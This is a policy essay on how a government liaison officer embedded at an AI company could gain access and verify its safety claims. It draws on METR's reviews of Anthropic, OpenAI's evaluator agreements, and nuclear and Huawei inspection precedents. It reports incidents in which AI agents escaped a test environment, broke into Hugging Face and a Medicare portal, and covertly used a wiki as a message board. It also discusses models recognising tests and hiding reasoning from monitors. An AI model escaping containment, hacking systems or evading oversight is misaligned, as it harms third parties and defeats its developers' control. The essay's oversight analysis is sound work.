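Although METR is a nonprofit, a government officer could copy some of its terms almost word for word. Others would need rewriting.

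The link to Anthropic's risk teams is well worth copying because nobody has to list every system in advance, and when the risk teams get a new tool, the officer can expect to get it too. But a company could quietly narrow her access by narrowing that of its own staff. Charnock and colleagues go further in their September paper, proposing that a developer give evaluators any additional information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. An officer's contract could easily include that rule.

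A government would have to accept the exclusion of customer data, probably in a stricter form, because many users who would tolerate a nonprofit researcher seeing their conversations with a model would object to a state official doing so. If an incident involved a customer, the officer could ask for a description of it with the names removed. The company's lawyers would also insist on withholding privileged material, because a company that voluntarily shows legal advice to a government may lose the right to keep it from opponents in court.

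Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the architecture applies less to an official, who does not normally work for a competitor. But her government might fund a national AI company or buy from one, and foreign spies would also be interested in her notes. A developer that withholds its architecture from METR is very unlikely to volunteer it to a ministry.

The separation from colleagues is the hardest term to copy. METR's six can work apart because they write the assessment themselves, but an officer is there to inform the people who sent her. If she found a worrying result in biology and could not describe it to her institute's biologists, perhaps nobody qualified would look at it. A sensible compromise would be to let her report to a list of named readers, perhaps the institute's director and five or six specialists, who sign the same confidentiality terms as she does.

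METR's right to publish matters less to a liaison officer, because her report goes to her employer. Her equivalent is a right to send the report home without the host's approval. A company can encourage its staff to talk to her but cannot make them. Leicht's prediction that a chat channel would go quiet when a government employee joined applies here, and METR's experience cannot show whether it is correct.

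### Six days at OpenAI

A short visit provides much less, as METR's work at OpenAI a few months earlier illustrates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved.

The two organisations sent a small team, which had six days on site. Its members could not query the model, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again in a similar situation. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They spent some of their time on basic questions, such as how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and on requesting a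 more comprehensive set of transcripts.

An evaluator who already had an access agreement could have skipped much of this, but she would not necessarily have seen more. If her agreement gave her no right to query unreleased models, she would have been refused, as the visitors were. An access agreement should therefore include incident terms that grant access to the model involved and to the original infrastructure records.

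METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI that summer for a longer exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, to test its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany them on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, a much weaker position than METR later obtained at Anthropic.

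The three-week test covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the researchers worked. The company later said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers said they had not verified the fixes. An officer with a standing post could have returned a month later to check.

### What OpenAI and Google have agreed since

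In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the separate pieces of work that the agreements cover. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. They will see selected unreleased models, training data, records of interventions during training, and behaviour that the monitoring system flagged. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will choose what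 to prioritise in that run. METR and OpenAI have agreed only on the outline of a second assessment, which would cover monitoring.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so thezvi compares the work to a contractor's. If Goodfire's staff can study those internals freely, they may have the kind of white-box access that no outside evaluator had tried in January.

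Measured against the ladder, OpenAI gives assessors generous access to models and training records but much less access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

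Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The approval rule would do more damage to a liaison officer's work. An engineer with a worry is unlikely to raise it if the first step is to notify the company, and hearing such worries early is one of the main reasons to have an officer there.

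OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. That is reasonable for a pilot, but the critics are right that it falls short of Altman's promise, because few employees need clearance to talk to a colleague. Apollo Research had itself written in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack the access they need.

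Google does not appear to have announced a comparable arrangement, though it signed the White House Accord. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum letter signed by more than 100 people, cites as encouraging the statements of several company leaders, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators and to be open about the access they give.

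Google has instead tried a form of testing that needs no visitors. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure computing environments. The design is meant to hide the questions from the developer and the model's internals from the evaluator. This could make test scores more trustworthy, since a company cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. But a government would learn nothing from it about how Google's staff use a model before release, so an officer who wanted that information would have to negotiate access from scratch.

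### Staff, clearance and nationality

Even an officer with excellent access has limited time to use it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with risk reviews, training documents and incident reports.

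A liaison post might have only one officer. If the company's monitoring flags 40 episodes a day and each takes half an hour to read properly, she would need 20 hours a day for reading alone. She could use AI models to sort the material, but METR and Redwood found them unreliable for this at OpenAI, and it would be awkward to rely on the company's own model to pick out evidence against the company.

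She therefore needs a narrow subject, and how the company responds to its own alarms would be a good choice. She could take a random sample of ten alerts a week and follow each to its end. Over a few months, she would learn a good deal about the company's habits. Larger teams need money that some governments have not provided. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the yearly allocation of the American testing center.

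Security clearance limits who can do the job. Some of the government's testing takes place in classified settings, and a developer may hold material from that work. In American facilities for the most sensitive intelligence, visitors hand over their personal devices and cleared staff constantly escort anyone without clearance. An officer under escort would struggle to speak privately with an engineer. Clearance can take months, so the sending body should obtain it before the post begins.

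The host will also ask how well the sending body protects its own systems. METR reported two security incidents this year. In the first, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A government institute is likely to attract more capable attackers.

An officer's nationality can matter even when the officer has a clearance, because one country need not recognise another's clearances, and American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, must get a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer would probably want the same right to refuse a particular officer, and the American government might too. A British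 institute should therefore give the company the officer's name and nationality during the negotiations, and ask for a written list of what that officer will be able to see.

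## How access becomes verification, and where it falls short

An officer with a written list of what she can see still has to decide how much of what she sees to believe. Verification means checking a host's claim against evidence that the host could not easily have shaped. An officer with a company laptop has plenty of access, but she verifies very little if she reads only what her hosts recommend.

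Suppose a company tells a liaison officer that no model acted outside its authorised scope last month. To check this, she has to state the claim in a form that could be proved false, list the evidence that should exist if it is true, obtain evidence that the company did not select, test it, and say how confident she is.

The liaison officer needs separate answers to three questions, because a company can do well on one and badly on the others. Is the claim true of the records the company showed her? Are those records complete? Is the system she examined the one the company uses?

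### A claim that could be false

As worded, the claim is almost impossible to disprove. "Model" might mean only the products on sale, or every half-trained version as well. If a model tried to open a forbidden file and failed, some engineers would say it hadn't acted. The company could decide afterwards that an action was within scope because nobody had prohibited it.

A better version would be: "Between 1 and 30 November, no model that the company was training or using sent a command to any computer system that was not on the written permission list for its task, whether or not the command worked." A single such command would disprove this claim. The claim also requires the company to write permission lists before tasks begin. If the company has not written them, that is a fairly serious first finding for the officer.

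The assurance checklist in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good example of this kind of drafting. It lists assumptions that METR wanted Anthropic to confirm and briefly explains each one. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. METR added that Anthropic should have been running monitoring that could be expected to detect this. Without that addition, a company that never looked could truthfully report that it had seen nothing. The officer should add a similar sentence to her own claim.

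Next, she lists the records that should exist if the claim is true. These include permission lists, logs of the models' commands, and monitoring alerts with notes on how staff dealt with each one. Network equipment should have its own record of outgoing connections, which she can compare with the logs. Bills for computing time may reveal runs that left no log.

The liaison officer should also consider what evidence would exist if the claim were false. Staff might have changed a password in a hurry or asked each other why a job had stopped. An attack on another company, like the one on Hugging Face, would leave traces on the victim's machines.

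A summary written for the officer is the easiest evidence for the company to shape. Automatic logs are harder to falsify if engineers rely on them for their own work, because several people might notice a change. Records held by a victim or an outside cloud provider are harder still. The officer will rarely get everything on her list, but she should insist on at least one source from people who had no part in preparing the claim.

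### How many records to read

Suppose the company has 10,000 task records for the month, and 20 of them show a model going outside its scope. The officer doesn't know this. She reads a random sample of the records.

Call the total number of records N, the number she draws n, and the number of bad records k. Any one bad record has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping her draw. For her to miss them all, every one of the k bad records has to escape, so her chance of seeing at least one is about

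1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The formula is approximate because it assumes that each bad record is missed independently of the others, which makes little difference when bad records are a small share of the total. If she checks 150 records in a month with 20 violations, she has about a 26% chance of finding at least one. She would need to check about 1,390 records to raise that chance to 95%.

The table gives her chance of seeing at least one bad record for different sample sizes.

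| Records drawn from 10,000 | If 1 is bad | If 20 are bad | If 200 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 8% | 55% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 26% | 95% |
| 500 | 5% | 64% | Over 99% |
| 1,390 | 14% | 95% | Over 99% |

A sample of 150 with no violations is therefore decent evidence that fewer than about 2% of the records are bad, but poor evidence that none are. If only one record were bad, the officer would have to draw 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling can rarely support the company's claim that there were no violations. She could ask the company to make a weaker claim, or have software search every record and then check the software's work.

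Time is the other difficulty. At half an hour each, 1,390 records would take one person about 17 working weeks. Reading ten a week would be enough for her to learn how staff respond to alerts, but at about 40 a month she would have only an 8% chance of catching one of the 20 violations. Hosts can also shorten a visit. According to NPR, SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment.

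She is more likely to find a violation if she reads the most suspicious records first. Suppose the company's monitoring flagged 1,200 of the 10,000 records, including 15 of the 20 that contain violations. If she draws her 150 records from the flagged group, her chance of seeing a violation rises from 26% to about 87%. But she can't find what the monitoring missed by reading only flagged records, so she should save part of her time for the other 8,800.

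The arithmetic so far assumes that she recognises every violation she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance with 1,390 records falls from 95% to about 76%. A colleague could test her by slipping in invented records with known violations. METR recommended a similar test of Anthropic's monitoring, using either incidents that people had identified or "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

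If the company picks the records, the formula no longer applies. A bad record's chance of reaching the officer then depends on the company's choice, and could easily be zero even if everyone is honest. An engineer who has to find "some typical logs" for a visitor will naturally leave out the run that crashed in a strange way.

The company should therefore first give her a numbered list of all the records, with a digital fingerprint of each (a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file). She should draw her numbers only after she has the list, using her own random number generator, and the company should deliver the matching records within a day or so. The fingerprints would reveal any later edits, but not records that the company had left off the list.

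### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

If a company runs a task on computers that aren't connected to its logging system, the officer will not find it by sampling the logs. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, mainly the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found that the nuclear material there broadly matched Iraq's accounts. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, both at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

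After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Within months, with help from foreign intelligence and a defector, they uncovered a large enrichment programme. The earlier inspectors had been largely right about the material Iraq showed them, but they had little means of checking whether Iraq had declared everything. The IAEA could in principle have asked for special inspections elsewhere, but had not used that power to look for undeclared sites.

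In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for states. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. The IAEA now distinguishes between concluding that a state has not diverted its declared material and concluding that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It draws the second, broader conclusion only for states with a protocol in force.

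An officer at an AI company could ask for a modest version of this. She would need a list of all the company's computing clusters, including those used to test experimental models. She could then compare the computing time the company paid for with the time recorded in its task logs. If 7% is missing, idle or faulty hardware probably explains some of it, but she can ask about the rest. Her contract should let her question teams that are not on the company's list.

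Tracking computing power is only partly like tracking uranium. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide from someone who can see the company's bills. But a model that misbehaves for ten minutes uses hardly any extra computing time, and a deleted log may leave no trace comparable to uranium dust. The company can also refuse to show the liaison officer a cluster that is unaccounted for.

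### Huawei and the code nobody could match

Even complete records are of limited use if they describe a different system from the one in operation. Britain spent years on this problem with Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment for British phone and broadband networks.

In 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the people who worked there normally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code themselves, a kind of first-hand access that liaison officers often lack. An Oversight Board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the work every year.

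Before network equipment can run source code, other programs must turn it into a binary. To show that the code they had read was the code in British networks, the Banbury staff had to build each product from source themselves and get a binary equivalent to the one Huawei had released.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes two obstacles to inspection. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only a subset of the source code to Banbury, and its engineers could not reliably build the same product twice. Huawei sent all the code again, three months ahead of the deadline, and every new package contained more code than before. The Board welcomed Huawei's cooperation, but the larger packages showed that the inspectors had been working with incomplete code.

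By then, a pilot with four products had produced a version of one that engineers could build repeatedly. A year later, no British operator had been able to install it, because it needed other software versions that were unavailable on British networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* traces the wider difficulty to Huawei's build process. Computers still contained leftovers from earlier builds when a new one began, and some outdated tools could produce different results from the same code. The Board could not be confident that the code examined in Banbury was exactly the code running in Britain.

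This was one reason why the Board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The other was the poor quality of the software. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and the NCSC saw no credible plan to fix the underlying defects. The Board could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made those defects fairly well understood. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, so disorderly engineering had been enough to make the check fail.

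The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later reported that the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. But Huawei had treated this as a special project, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The centre also had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station across four British operators. The Board still gave only limited assurance, since matching confirms that inspectors have read the right code but not that the code is good.

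In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the Board recorded further progress on matching but insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose which products the centre examined. A contractual matter had limited that freedom in practice during the year. A liaison officer's contract should therefore let her choose which records and systems she checks, and state that no other agreement with the company overrides this right.

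An AI company may run several versions of a model under one name. Each version combines weights with standing instructions, safety classifiers and software tools, and staff can change any of these. Checking the weights should be easier than matching Huawei's code, because nobody has to rebuild the model. An engineer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights the safety institute tested and compare it with the fingerprint of those on the company's servers.

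The officer should choose the servers herself and watch the engineer take the model's fingerprints. Even if the fingerprints match, the model may behave quite differently with other instructions or more tools, so she also needs dated records of its instructions and tool access. She should repeat the check after every major update, because a result from March may no longer apply to the system running in June.

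### What METR could verify at Anthropic

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the best public evidence of what outsiders can verify by reading documents and asking questions. METR completed both before its employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026.

In its October 2025 review, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here meant actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests, and agreed that the risk was very low.

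Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought during training. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out without behaving any better. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication. Follow-up questions can be very effective at catching this kind of error because the company isn't trying to hide the answer.

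METR had less success checking whether its information was complete. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that their accounts would be independent. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence, and someone who volunteers for it may not be typical of the staff. METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers, an easy precaution that any officer could copy.

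METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of how much computing a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used these estimates to support part of its argument, that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models. METR also depended heavily on Anthropic's word to answer two questions on the checklist: whether METR's access was good enough to bring out the best performance Anthropic had seen internally, and whether Anthropic had told METR about every special tool or setting the model needed.

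When METR published the review, it acknowledged that it had accepted many claims in good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. A dishonest company could have given false answers to the checklist, and one interview would probably not have exposed them.

In the review, METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. This bears directly on the officer's claim about authorised scope. Until a company makes that effort and shares the results, its statement that it found no concerning incidents is weak evidence, because nobody can tell how hard it looked.

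The May 2026 review concerned a different claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) details the survey's flaws.

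The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write their own percentage.

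Five employees had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Still, the method was lopsided, because employees who had wrongly given a reassuring answer got no such chance to reconsider. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

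Anthropic had asked about full automation, so even a perfect survey would not have supported its argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

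METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more. An officer assessing an unreleased model has no record of public use to rely on, so she would need better evidence from the company than METR received.

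Anthropic planned to correct its report, and METR wrote a second version of its review that anticipated the changes. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first presented it. It is also good for an officer to assess a company's claims as first presented, because her government will want to know how reliable they are when no one has corrected them.

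### Models that notice a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. An officer who has confirmed that she is testing the right weights may therefore still learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

In its October 2025 review, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that Opus 4 recognised when it was being tested. The model might have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them in writing, which would leave no sign in its chain of thought. METR was less worried about this in Opus 4 because the model's abilities were limited. That reassurance weakens as models improve. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR in autumn 2026, warned that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

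Others are less pessimistic about current models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that today's systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. A model that cheats on a coding exercise to get a better score is a nuisance, but much less dangerous than one that behaves well for months to gain more access.

For the claim about authorised scope, the officer can partly avoid the problem by using records of ordinary work, because a model is less likely to treat a routine task as a test. She can also compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use. If it never touches a forbidden system in 500 tests but does so several times in real use, she should trust the tests less. Neither method helps with a model that treats every task as possibly monitored, or with dangerous abilities that ordinary work never requires.

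### Saying how sure she is

The format of METR's reviews would also be useful for reporting an officer's findings. For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR rated the reasoning and the information provided separately, then stated whether it agreed, so it could agree with a conclusion while finding the evidence inadequate. An officer who has to give a single verdict might feel obliged to call a poorly supported claim false, or to let it pass because it is probably true.

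Her report on the November claim might contain a table like this one, with invented results.

| Question | What she did | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the records shown? | Read 1,390 of 10,000 records, drawn at random, and found no violation. Recognised nine out of ten violations planted as a test. | If there had been 20 violations, she would have had about a 93% chance of finding one. |
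| Are the records complete? | Compared logs with network records for five days of her choice. They matched, but one research cluster kept no network records. | Fairly good evidence for most of the company, none for that cluster. |
| Is it the system in use? | Compared fingerprints of the weights on ten servers. All matched. Did not check the models' standing instructions. | The weights were probably the right ones. Their instructions may have differed. |

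The 93% is the chance that her check would have found at least one violation if there had been 20. It is not the probability that the company's claim is true, which also depends on how likely violations were to begin with and on what happened in the research cluster. She could tell a minister who wants one sentence that she found no violation in the records she checked, that she could have missed a small number, and that she cannot vouch for the research cluster.

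## What an officer can do without inspecting systems

A host that keeps one research cluster closed to the officer may decide to close all its systems to her, including models, logs and code. She then has only visitor access to the building, a few contacts, a meeting every week or two, and whatever the company publishes. She cannot answer any of the three verification questions, because all of them require records.

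Companies may well offer governments this version of the post first, because they would have to give up so little. It resembles the posts that the Danish and European technology envoys already hold, but covers a narrower subject. Whether it is worth a salary depends on how the officer uses the meetings and on what other sources the government has.

### Work that needs no inspection

A liaison officer's most obvious job is to be the person each side calls when something goes wrong. A company whose model has broken into a foreign government's computers may not know which of a dozen agencies to tell. The officer can settle this before an incident happens. She needs a phone number that somebody answers at night, a deputy, a secure way to send files, and a short list of the facts to include in the first notice. She should also rehearse with an invented incident twice a year, because contact lists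 go out of date quickly.

A liaison officer can explain each side's terms and procedures to the other. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misalignment and a framework for reporting it, where misalignment means model behaviour that the developer did not intend. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons, and OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. An officer who understood the framework would warn her ministry that the cases most likely to concern it were the ones OpenAI had not yet published. Without that warning, officials who found nothing about their country in the six reports might conclude that nothing had happened there.

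The company needs explanations too. It may not know which government inbox is only for tips from the public, or that a minister who learns of a breach may soon have to tell parliament.

An officer can also compare what the company tells her with what it tells the public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Suppose a manager had assured an officer in August that the company had published every such case. After the September admission, she would know that the manager had either misled her or been misinformed,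 and she would trust his next assurance less. But this method can't catch a company that makes the same false statement in private and in public.

She can also notice staff changes and delays. For example, the head of monitoring may stop coming to meetings, a launch may slip by three weeks, or an engineer who used to reply within the hour may start copying in a lawyer. Each of these has many innocent explanations, such as a new baby or a late delivery of chips. The officer should write down the date and ask about the change, but she should not send home a theory about the cause. If several changes involve the same model within two weeks, she should ask someone senior about them.

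Finally, she can pass requests to people who can inspect systems. A safety institute with a testing agreement, or evaluators embedded at the company, might be able to check a rumour that she cannot. They may have to keep their findings from her, but she can still suggest where to look. This is especially useful for a country with few testers of its own. The UK government says its safety institute's partnership with Australia's will make staff exchanges possible, which would give an Australian officer a colleague to ask.

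### What a reassurance is worth

Most weeks, the officer will ask whether anything has gone wrong and the company will say no. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that answer should change her estimate of the chance that something has gone wrong. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose that before the meeting she puts the chance of a serious unreported problem at 10%. A company without a problem always says "nothing to report". A company with one says the same thing 80% of the time. If p is her starting estimate and q is the chance that a company with a problem says "nothing to report", then

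P(problem, given "nothing to report") = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the answer is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have a problem, and 80 of those tell the officer they have nothing to report. The 900 without a problem all say the same. She therefore hears 980 reassurances, 80 of which are false, so a reassurance lowers the chance that a company has a problem only from 10% to about 8%.

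Now suppose that the law requires companies to disclose serious problems and punishes those that don't, so that only 20 of the 100 keep quiet. The officer hears 920 reassurances, 20 of them false, and the chance that a reassurance is false falls to about 2%. The same words from a manager are now much stronger evidence, because the company risks punishment if it conceals a problem.

A company may also be unaware of its problem. Suppose 50 of the 100 haven't noticed theirs. Even if every company that knew of a problem reported it, those 50 would honestly say they had nothing to report.

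| Companies with a problem | Share that say "nothing to report" | Chance of a problem after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Most keep quiet | 80% | About 8% |
| Half are unaware, and the rest disclose | 50% | About 5% |
| Most notice and disclose | 20% | About 2% |

A disclosure duty can therefore achieve the 2% only if companies also look for problems. A government that drafts one should also require monitoring, because otherwise it will reward companies for not looking.

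An officer learns less from a repeated reassurance than she might think. If ten weekly reassurances were independent, they would reduce the chance of a problem to about 1%. But a company that is unaware of a problem in the first week will probably still be unaware in the second, and one that has decided to hide it will probably keep hiding it. So she may feel much safer after ten pleasant meetings even though she has learned hardly anything since the first.

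The officer can make concealment a little riskier by asking specific questions in writing. For example, she could ask whether any model has entered a government system in her country without permission since 1 June, which is harder to dodge than a general question about whether everything is all right. If a named executive signs the answer and it turns out to be false, the government will know whom to blame. Without a law backing the question, though, the executive mostly risks embarrassment.

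### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which is run by the government agency Services Australia.

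The harm was small. OpenAI told Information Age, in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But the government did not learn of the breach until September, and the news then spread slowly within it.

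| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the breach | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 days | OpenAI had not found it |
| Telling Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI was checking the facts |
| Reaching senior officials | 10 September onwards | 9 days | The notice went to a public inbox |

A liaison officer could have done little about the delay in noticing the breach. If she had asked in July, OpenAI's staff would have told her in good faith that they had nothing to report. The company found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. She might have asked the reviewers to search first for web addresses ending in .gov.au, which would have been a small request. That could have saved some time, but only if somebody in Canberra had thought of it before any sign of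 an Australian case appeared.

Of OpenAI's two delays, the delay in telling Australia was the easier one for the company to avoid and the one an officer could have shortened. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". If Australia and OpenAI had already agreed that the country's officer would hear of any suspected breach within three days, however incomplete the facts, the company would have had no reason to wait for certainty. A month's delay matters because Services Australia could not fix a vulnerability it did not know about. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years.

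But Australia already had contacts at OpenAI. The company had hired Kate Pounder, a former head of Australia's Tech Council, as its local policy liaison, according to On Line Opinion's *Big tech says AI could boost Australia’s economy by $115 billion*. Emails released by the industry department, DISR (2026), show that she sent officials a press release and a draft blog post in December 2025. Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman in California in early September, about a week before the notice. It is unclear whether Pounder or Altman knew of the breach at the time. The two sides had a working channel but no agreed rule for sharing bad news through it. Without such a rule, a liaison officer might have spent August on other work, such as arranging the minister's visit.

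A liaison officer would certainly have helped with the delay inside government. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. They started checking the vulnerability after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

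By then OpenAI had decided to tell Australia, and its email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. An officer who knew which official to call, even at night, could have cut the nine days to a few hours without seeing any logs or having to persuade anyone. She could also have agreed on the timing of a public statement, which would have helped because the messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

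### The hearing and what followed

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney after Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government had depended on the company both to find the breach and to disclose it.

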